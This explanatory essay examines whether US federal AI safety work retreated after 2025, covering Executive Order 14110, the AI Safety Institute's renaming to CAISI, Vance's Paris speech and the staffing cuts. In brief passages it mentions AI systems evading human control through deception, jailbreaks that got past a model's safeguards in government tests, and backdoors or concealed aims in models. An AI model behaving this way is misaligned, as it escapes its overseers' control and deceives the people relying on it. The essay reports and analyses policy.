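# How complete was the US federal retreat from AI safety after 2025?

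## Federal AI safety work before 2025, and what a retreat would mean

In government, AI safety means assessing whether artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour, and preventing that harm. Federal work on it was still new when Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025. It rested mainly on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023, and on the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office that tested new models by agreement with their developers. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His administration has since renamed the institute twice, but its staff kept testing models, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to let federal agencies examine advanced models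 before release. Observers disagree about whether this adds up to a retreat from AI safety, and the answer depends partly on how much federal safety work existed before 2025.

Most of the work concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The term has no fixed technical definition because a frontier model becomes an ordinary one within a year or two. A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model's capabilities or safeguards before its public release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Nobody can recall a model once its weights (the trained parameters that determine its outputs) are available for anyone to download.

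### Executive Order 14110

Biden called the order the "most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from the risks of AI, as quoted in a critical paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The order's provisions on frontier models applied to "dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. Only the third concerns what a model might do by itself rather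 than what a malicious person might do with it. A model with added safeguards still met the definition.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. These companies had to keep the government informed of current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on how to run those tests, companies had to report any they had already done on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their clusters' locations and computing power.

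Biden left the exact technical boundary to the Commerce Department and set thresholds to apply in the meantime. The duty covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations (elementary arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The duty also covered any cluster that was housed in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second between its machines, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

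The Mercatus Center described section 4.2 as imposing "testing and reporting requirements", which is accurate about reporting but less so about testing. Companies had to report test results, but the section set no minimum score and did not require approval before release, so it allowed a developer to release a model even after reporting an alarming result.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden needed an existing statute that let the government demand information from private firms. He chose the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence. Mercatus contrasted that purpose with the order's wider concerns, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. The contrast is fair for the order as a whole but weaker for the reporting requirement, which dealt largely with weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights.

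In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding the reporting duty to its regulations on surveys of the defence industrial base, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers above the 10^26 threshold would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of their plans for the following six months and then answer its questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal also raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry (2024), based on a copy collected that November.

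Much of the rest of section 4 instructed federal agencies. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security was to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. Another provision encouraged companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that the order had called for, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

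### The AI Safety Institute

AISI was part of NIST and did much of the technical work. After the order, the Biden administration set it up to "advance the science of AI safety", in the words of NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI was not a regulator and could not compel a company to submit a model, fine one that refused, or stop a release, so it could test models only with companies' consent.

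On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with AISI. The companies agreed to give AISI access to their major new models before and after public release, and to collaborate on research into how to measure and reduce risks. AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later noted that they also lacked provisions for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

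The first results appeared on 19 November 2024, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AISI and the UK institute had each tested the model before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and passed their findings to the company. They ran separate tests on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, and compared the scores with those of an earlier version and two OpenAI models. In some tests the model answered set questions. In others it worked as an agent, using software tools step by step until it finished a task or reached the step limit.

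The model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), against 14 (35%) for the best comparison model. That gap is too small to mean much, and the testers warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The model did better at improving other machine-learning models, scoring 57% against 48% for the best comparison model, on an AISI scale where 100% was the best human result. In biology, it mostly fell well below human experts when it worked alone, but it sometimes beat them when AISI gave it access to bioinformatics software. The UK institute withheld its own biological findings.

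AISI tested the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The UK institute also used jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and they called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before these findings were published. The agreement allowed this. At the time, AISI could find a problem and describe it to the developer, who then decided what to do.

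The two institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way, though NIST listed only three subjects for that exercise and did not include safeguards. AISI also drafted voluntary guidelines for developers on managing misuse risk, with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber threats.

### Why one signature could undo most of it

Both houses of Congress must pass a statute, and repealing it normally takes another statute. An executive order is a president's instruction, and its legal authority comes from the Constitution or from powers Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it at will, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Executive Orders*, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

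Federal agencies' products fall between the two, and some are harder to undo than others. A 2016 Research Service analysis, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, said that a new president can immediately tell agencies to withdraw guidance they issued at their own discretion. Repealing a formal rule takes longer because the agency has to follow set procedures.

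The reporting duty would have gained some of that protection if the Bureau of Industry and Security had finished its rule. Because the rule was still a proposal, the only part of the order that directly bound frontier developers depended on the order itself. AISI was also vulnerable, because Congress had not created it by statute. A new Commerce Secretary could rename it and change its mission without a vote in Congress.

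The Defense Production Act stayed in force after the revocation, and a later president could use it for the same purpose. The revocation also did not affect the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were separate documents that the government and the companies later renegotiated.

### Three names for one office

NIST's testing office has changed its name twice, so from here on "the center" refers to it under any of its names. It was AISI until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides from that month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems.

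The third name came from a government-wide change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the preferred federal term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the federal term has no such threshold. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), so agencies had to adopt the term before it was legally defined.

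By 12 October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 description of the center's role as industry's contact, with "AI" changed to "SI".

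### What would count as a retreat

"Safety work" covers at least seven activities, and a government can drop one while keeping another. For example, it can stop using the word "safety" but continue testing, or expand testing but keep the results secret.

| Kind of work | In place in January 2025 | What withdrawal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | "Safe" or "safety" in the titles of the order and the institute | Officials disown the aim as well as the word |
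| Testing | Two published evaluations of American models, both with the UK institute | Federal staff stop measuring what frontier models can do |
| Research | AISI's work on test methods; instructions to the Energy Department to build testing tools | Agencies stop studying how models fail and how people can control them |
| Review before release | Early access to two companies' models, by agreement | The government sees new models only when the public does |
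| Independent and public findings | Published results, with no duty to publish | Testers lose the freedom to report what they find, or their results stay secret |
| Binding rules | A reporting duty that rested on an executive order | Developers owe the government nothing that it can enforce |
| International cooperation | Joint tests with the UK institute; a new network of national institutes, which first met in San Francisco | American staff leave the shared work |

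A complete retreat would mean withdrawal from all seven. A fair comparison also has to allow for how uneven the starting points were. Biden's officials spoke about safety often and had begun to cooperate with other governments. But review before release depended on the voluntary cooperation of two companies, and the only binding rule for frontier developers was a duty to report. There was no licensing system for the Trump administration to abandon. If it later built a stronger form of review than Biden's, that would count as an advance on this measure, whatever officials called it.

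The yardstick doesn't specify how broad a range of dangers the work has to cover. The 2023 executive order listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and hacking. Observers of the period after 2025 disagree about whether an office that tested only for weapons and hacking would still be doing AI safety.

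## The view that Washington repudiated AI safety

By the summer of 2025, many people who followed American AI policy believed that the federal government had abandoned AI safety as an aim, not just reduced its work on it. Some deplored the change. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security*, an essay on AISI's new name, described a "subtle but determined shift" away from safety science and towards accelerationism, which puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness above everything else. Others approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought earlier international AI summits had been pessimistic and foreboding, and concluded that the US government "wanted no part of those efforts" (Nextgov, *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed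 paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Critics and supporters therefore gave much the same account of events, although both had a motive to overstate it, because critics wanted to raise an alarm and supporters wanted to claim a victory. They based their account on a series of official acts between 20 January and 3 June 2025.

### The revocation and Order 14179

Trump revoked Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The AI order was 59th on the list, between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions relating to the West Bank. Trump justified the list with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI. On its own, the revocation is as consistent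 with a general effort to undo Biden's work as with an objection to safety testing. Trump also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI, and to recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

Three days later, Trump gave a reason specific to AI in Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that existing policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation". He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears only once, in the title of the earlier order he had revoked. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action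 plan.

Section 5 of the new order had the most practical force. Revoking an executive order does not cancel the guidance and other products agencies have already issued under it, so Trump told his advisers on science, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security to review all of them immediately. The three advisers had to identify any action that was, or even "may be", inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

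Trump named only two documents for revision, both budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. He did not mention AISI, NIST's guidelines for developers or the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule, and he did not require anyone to publish the results of the review. In the weeks that followed, NIST staff who had written red-teaming guidelines under Biden's order knew that the White House would judge their work by its contribution to American dominance, but they had no published list of what would be kept.

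The revocation did end the reporting duty for developers of very large models. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that it "did not undo Biden's creation of the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

Trump later gave a harsher account of the revocation. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the policy he had revoked as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That supports the repudiation view, since he was now plainly objecting to how Biden had governed AI. But it is hard to defend as a description of the old rules on frontier models, which required reports but no approval before release.

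### What Vance said in Paris

The most quoted evidence is a speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip in office (Stancy 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). The summit was the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the hosts had dropped "safety" from the title before Vance arrived. National Public Radio's presenter said the series was "becoming less and less about safety" (Shivaram 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). Vance opened by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and not safety, which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

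Vance used the word "safety" five times in a speech of about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Critics best remember his line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said power stations and chip factories would win it instead.

He used the word "safety" twice more in an argument about motives. He said that the people who demand regulation most loudly often already have an advantage in the market, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Economists call this problem regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The argument is a serious one against some kinds of licensing, but it has less force against AISI, which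 tested models from the largest developers and imposed no costs on anyone else.

Much of the speech was about regulation in general. Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he promised an action plan that avoided "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", meaning one that restricts a technology before anyone has shown it does harm. He also complained about the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, and about what it costs small firms to comply with the GDPR, its data protection law. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" other governments putting more pressure on American technology companies.

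He also attacked ideological bias in AI, recalling image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He said his administration would ensure that American AI systems never restricted citizens' right to free speech.

Vance's examples, which concerned content moderation, privacy law and the politics of image generators, had little to do with the work of AISI, whose published evaluations dealt with biology, hacking, software development and safeguards against misuse. He did not mention the institute or the testing of models. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation. That description is accurate, but it is narrower than a rejection of AI safety, since a government can refuse to license models in advance and still want to know what they can do.

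Vance also acknowledged more risk than his famous lines suggest. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance and spread propaganda. He promised that the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and would work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also agreed that governments should stop predators from reaching children online.

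Near the end he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He compared AI to the sword, which he called dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. He added that his enthusiasm did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

The dangers Vance acknowledged all involved harm by people or states. He did not mention AI systems that might evade human control, a risk Biden's order had listed alongside weapons and hacking. People who regard loss of control as the central problem of AI safety therefore have good reason to read the speech as a dismissal. He did accept the problem that most concerns others, misuse by hostile states, but objected to the usual European remedy.

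### The declaration that Britain did not sign either

On the day of the speech, more than 60 nations signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States was "noticeably absent" from the list, according to the Associated Press (2025). Meyer summarised the statement as a call for responsible AI development. The Associated Press saw the episode as part of a three-way rift between a hands-off United States, a strictly regulated Europe, and a China that was expanding AI through state-backed technology giants.

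Britain also declined to sign, and it would be hard to accuse it of having repudiated AI safety, since it had held the first safety summit and ran a testing institute that had worked alongside AISI. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), a British spokesman said the text did not sufficiently address national security and the challenge that AI poses to it. He denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. His complaint was nearly the opposite of Vance's, because the British wanted the statement to say more about danger.

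The refusal is hard to interpret without knowing the reason for it, and Vance's speech is the best guide to the American reason. He wanted a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", and the statement came from a summit whose European participants he had just rebuked. Declining such a pledge also ended no American agency's programme, but it affected what other governments could expect from Washington.

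Some days later Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-fuelled disinformation. Meyer described this as part of a wider move away from the concerns of 2023. The dates alone can't show that Britain was following an American lead, and the spokesman's remarks suggest that British ministers already wanted more emphasis on security.

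### Jobs and wording at NIST

AISI showed signs of trouble in early 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February after a year in the post. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quoted her farewell message, in which she wrote that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright". The director of NIST, AISI's parent agency, had left at the start of the year to run a standards organisation. Such departures are common around a change of president and are weak evidence of a change in policy, but they left both bodies without permanent leaders when the administration began to cut the federal workforce.

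Two weeks later Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was about to dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would fall on probationary staff, who were generally in their first year at the agency. AISI was little more than a year old and most of its staff were on probation, so Meyer judged that the institute was "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the country would lose "the eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

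These reports described a plan. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, relayed a more exact figure of 497 jobs that sources at NIST expected the agency to lose. The same figures weaken the idea that safety was the target. The cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the staff who handled incentives under the government's semiconductor programme, and 67% of the staff on that programme's research side. A cut designed to punish AI safety would probably not have taken most of the people who were bringing chip factories to the United States, a goal that Vance had promoted in Paris a week earlier. More probably, the administration was dismissing whoever was easiest to dismiss, without much care for what happened to AISI. That could have destroyed the office as surely as hostility, but AISI survived, and Lutnick renamed it in June.

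A change in the wording of AISI's agreement with its partners gives the repudiation view better support. AISI worked with a consortium of outside partners under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint projects between a federal laboratory and other organisations. In early March 2025 NIST sent the members a new version. It instructed scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The institute itself kept "Safety" in its name for another three months.

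Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote in April that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. The new agreement came about six weeks after Order 14179, so the language of a presidential policy statement could quickly become part of the terms of someone's research.

The instruction probably hurt research on fairness more than research on dangerous capabilities, even though NIST struck out the names of both. A team that measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon could describe the same experiments as security research and carry on. A team studying whether a model treated groups of people fairly could not do this, because NIST had disowned the purpose of its work in the new wording.

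### Lutnick on "censorship and regulations"

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It quoted Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

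Lutnick came closer than any other official to condemning AISI's work, but what he said describes the institute poorly. AISI had no regulatory powers, and neither of its published evaluations dealt with what a chatbot may say about politics. He may have had the wider Biden programme in mind, or European law, since his complaint about censorship resembles the one Vance made in Paris. People outside the government heard a cabinet secretary accuse someone of censorship while announcing the end of a safety institute, and they naturally concluded that Washington had repudiated AI safety.

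In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that the center would ensure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the following day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick wanted both to free innovators from standards and to hold them to standards. Carvao saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Tech Policy Press' mockingly titled *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* was harsher and treated the announcement as one of several favours to the technology industry.

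Accounts differed even on whether the institute had closed. The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), written by the host of a gala dinner that Lutnick addressed that evening, described Trump as "closing" it. The Commerce Department called the change a reform, kept the center inside NIST and gave it a list of evaluations to run. At the dinner, Lutnick described the center as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", which would also have been a fair description of AISI.

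### From words to policy

Most of these acts were statements, so the repudiation view depends on the inference that what officials say about safety will decide what the government does about it. There is a good argument for this inference, because statements can weaken safety work without an order to shut anything down. Federal managers justify their budgets by the president's stated aims, and a programme whose purpose is no longer among them is hard to defend when someone is looking for savings. Young researchers notice which subjects their superiors avoid mentioning, and choose others. Foreign governments that had planned their own work around an American partner change their plans.

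AISI was more exposed to such pressure than most federal offices because no statute established it and most of its staff were probationary employees. Section 5 of Order 14179 also required officials to check existing work against the order's statement of policy, and NIST changed the terms of its research agreement within weeks.

Lutnick's record weakens this inference, however, because his tone was twice a poor guide to how AISI would be treated. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he praised NIST's "greatest scientists in the world" and their understanding of AI, and he proposed a light-touch approach in which the United States set standards that other countries would follow. Within about three weeks, the press reported that NIST might lose a seventh of its staff. In a June announcement, he used hostile language but gave the renamed office more evaluations to do.

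A stricter test is what each act stopped. The revocation of Biden's order ended developers' duty to report, the one binding federal rule on frontier models. It also lifted his instructions to the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security on AI and weapons of mass destruction, though both departments could continue that work under their own powers. NIST's new agreement changed the terms for AISI's research partners. The job cuts threatened to close the institute, but it survived. The Paris speech, the unsigned declaration and Lutnick's remark announced priorities but did not immediately close any programme.

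By June 2025, the claim of repudiation was well founded for official language and binding rules. For testing and research, it was still a prediction that staffing, funding and partnerships would change to match the language. That prediction would be wrong if the renamed office's staff kept examining the same companies' models for the same dangers.

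## The view that the work continued under another name

Some who had most wanted AISI to survive welcomed Lutnick's June 2025 announcement. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in the group's announcement, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He attributed the mission's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public.

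Carson also wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority. Established programmes get funding more easily than new ones, so he had a reason to stress continuity. Trade reporters without that interest reached much the same conclusion. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted the move away from the word "safety" but judged the office's primary role to be "more or less the same". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* expected the office to continue its guidance, testing and evaluations under an administration that preferred light regulation.

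Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told a House hearing in January 2026 that AISI and CAISI had "many of the same functions", MeriTalk reported. His example was an inventory of technical tools, standards and test methods for AI, which AISI began and CAISI continued. Obernolte wanted CAISI to give that inventory to the regulators of particular industries, because a model that is too risky for a pacemaker may be harmless in a video game.

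The testimony closest to the center comes from two anonymous people familiar with its role, who said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center also still used the word "safety" in at least one job title. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known technical figures in the field, was working there as head of AI safety.

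### AISI's aims and CAISI's six tasks

The continuity view rests mainly on comparing what the two versions of the office were supposed to do. In May 2024, AISI set out its aims in a strategic vision with two principles, which the U.S. Department of Commerce summarised as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". According to Tech Policy Press, three missions followed from these principles: to develop standard measurements for frontier AI, work with other countries on reducing risk, and advance the science of testing for safety.

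In its June 2025 statement the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI a list of six tasks. The center was to:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
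- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- develop evaluation methods and run tests with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

| Area of work | AISI | CAISI's tasks in June 2025 | Result |
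|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Dangerous capabilities | Published tests on biology and hacking; draft guidance that also covered chemical misuse | Tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept |
| Guidelines | Voluntary guidance for developers on misuse | Guidelines and voluntary standards, with an emphasis on security | Kept, with a new emphasis |
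| Adversaries' models | No published evaluations | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and other covert behaviour | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperation on reducing risk | Resistance to foreign regulation; dominance of standards | Replaced |
| Science of AI safety | A founding principle | Not listed | Dropped |
| Marking AI-made content | A priority for AISI's first director | Not listed | Dropped |

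The agreements and the tests matter most to the continuity view, and the department kept both. It also named the dangers that AISI had worked on. It introduced the three examples with "such as", which left room for others, but it did not define "demonstrable". An official could use that word to exclude any danger not yet shown in a test.

The department's June statement did not specify when testing would take place, whereas the 2024 agreements had provided for access to models before release. It also did not mention tests of safeguards, which AISI had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

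The missing promise of early testing mattered less than it might have. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to "conduct pre-deployment evaluations". A spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing", but the parties had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the White House's strategy of July 2025.

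Most of the added work concerned foreign models. The department wanted the center to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that a particular input triggers. Finding them takes some of the same skills as testing whether a model is concealing aims of its own, a central worry in AI safety. But the department limited the task to adversaries' systems and treated covert behaviour as something a hostile state might plant.

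The biggest change was in foreign relations. AISI had worked with other governments to reduce the risks of AI, while CAISI was told to protect American companies from those governments' rules. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), a source who saw an early draft of the announcement thought it gave the office "largely the same responsibilities" as before, including international engagement. The final announcement kept the engagement but changed its purpose. Cooperation still continued, and in July 2026 UK AISI, the British institute, published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

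Of the items the department dropped, marking AI-made content matters least to a debate about severe harm. Nextgov recalled that Elizabeth Kelly had spoken in March 2024 of using watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real. Dropping the science of safety is more serious, because it was AISI's stated reason for doing the rest. Unlike an office that exists to understand how AI systems fail, one that exists to protect national security and promote commerce needs a security or commercial reason for each new study.

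Tech Policy Press described the change of name as a pivot between "two competing visions" of AI governance, one focused on long-term risk and public accountability and the other on innovation and competition. This describes the aims fairly but the daily work less well, since an evaluator measuring whether a model could help someone break into a computer network would do much the same under either vision. Carson's phrase is accurate if the "core mission" was to test advanced models for dangerous uses, but not if it was the wider science that AISI promised in 2024.

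### The case for a new name

Supporters of continuity could also see an advantage in losing the old name. The fullest version of this reasoning is in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in March 2025 by Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House and helped write the AI Action Plan. Ball explained why the old name had become a liability, though he did not propose a new one.

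Ball argued that under Biden, "AI safety" had come to cover everything from algorithmic bias and misinformation to human extinction. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of black Founding Fathers, critics of safety policy blamed the whole field. Many people in Washington believed that AISI was making AI "woke" or censoring it. Ball knew of no AISI document that matched this description, and he pointed out that most of the institute's staff came from the part of the field concerned with catastrophic risk, where bias and misinformation were not major priorities. If anything, he thought the charge applied to NIST.

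On this view, the word "safety" got AISI blamed for work it did not do. A new name would let a Republican administration keep the testers while telling its supporters it had got rid of something they disliked. That would explain why Lutnick's attack on "censorship" appeared alongside so many familiar tasks, though it doesn't prove that he meant to protect anyone.

Ball also gave conservatives reasons to want the office itself. He thought judging whether AI could contribute to biological attacks or large-scale hacking was plainly a government function. AISI already had the technical staff and agreements with companies. It also had no power to regulate, which removed most of his objections to a government AI office. If the administration closed it, officials would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere.

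He wanted AISI to do more than look for catastrophic risks. In his example, a hospital's technology chief is thinking of buying an AI system to update health records. The state regulator has told hospitals to use AI responsibly and write a report about it, but cannot say what good performance would look like. AISI could publish tools for building tests that simulate real tasks, so that hospitals could measure reliability and regulators could write more exact rules. He was presenting evaluation as a help to business, much as the Commerce Department presented CAISI three months later.

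Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, which casts some doubt on the idea that the final name was a deliberate disguise. Officials who thought the word "safety" would doom the office probably would not have kept the word in the planned name. They may have changed their minds late, or the final name may have had more to do with Lutnick's wish to promote standards.

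### Did the name protect the office?

AISI had already survived the threat that most worried its supporters when its name changed, so the new name was not what saved it. On Trump's first day back in office, the government's personnel agency suggested that departments consider dismissing probationary staff, and Ball noted that virtually everyone at AISI was on probation. The agency later added to its memo that it was not ordering dismissals. In late May, when the institute still had "Safety" in its name, Axios wrote that it had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Musk led.

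Republican support for the institute also predated its new name. In February 2025, Obernolte, who still called it the Safety Institute, announced that he would reintroduce a bill to give it a basis in statute (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). He had sponsored such a bill in the previous Congress.

The renaming may have made the office easier for the White House to endorse. At the January 2026 hearing, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described codifying CAISI as an "important part of the larger AI agenda" and told Obernolte that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). It seems very unlikely that a Trump official would have asked for more money for something called the AI Safety Institute a year after Vance's speech in Paris.

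However, Kratsios and Obernolte had different work in mind for the center. Obernolte called its evaluations of models "essential", whereas Kratsios wanted it to focus on what NIST was "really good at", by which he meant standards. If the center had followed Kratsios closely, it could have gained money and a statute under its new name while doing less of the testing that Carson had called its core mission.

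Support in Congress is better evidence that the office had become politically safe. Roll Call (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it. The same week, City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, published *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), which argued that the center had "the right focus".

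The House Science Committee also adopted amendments, by voice vote, that would extend the center's work to interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and to assessing AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Neither subject is in Lutnick's list of tasks, and both are familiar concerns of people who worry about losing control of AI. Because the bill left the word "safety" out of the center's name, these amendments are the best sign that a neutral label can make room for safety work.

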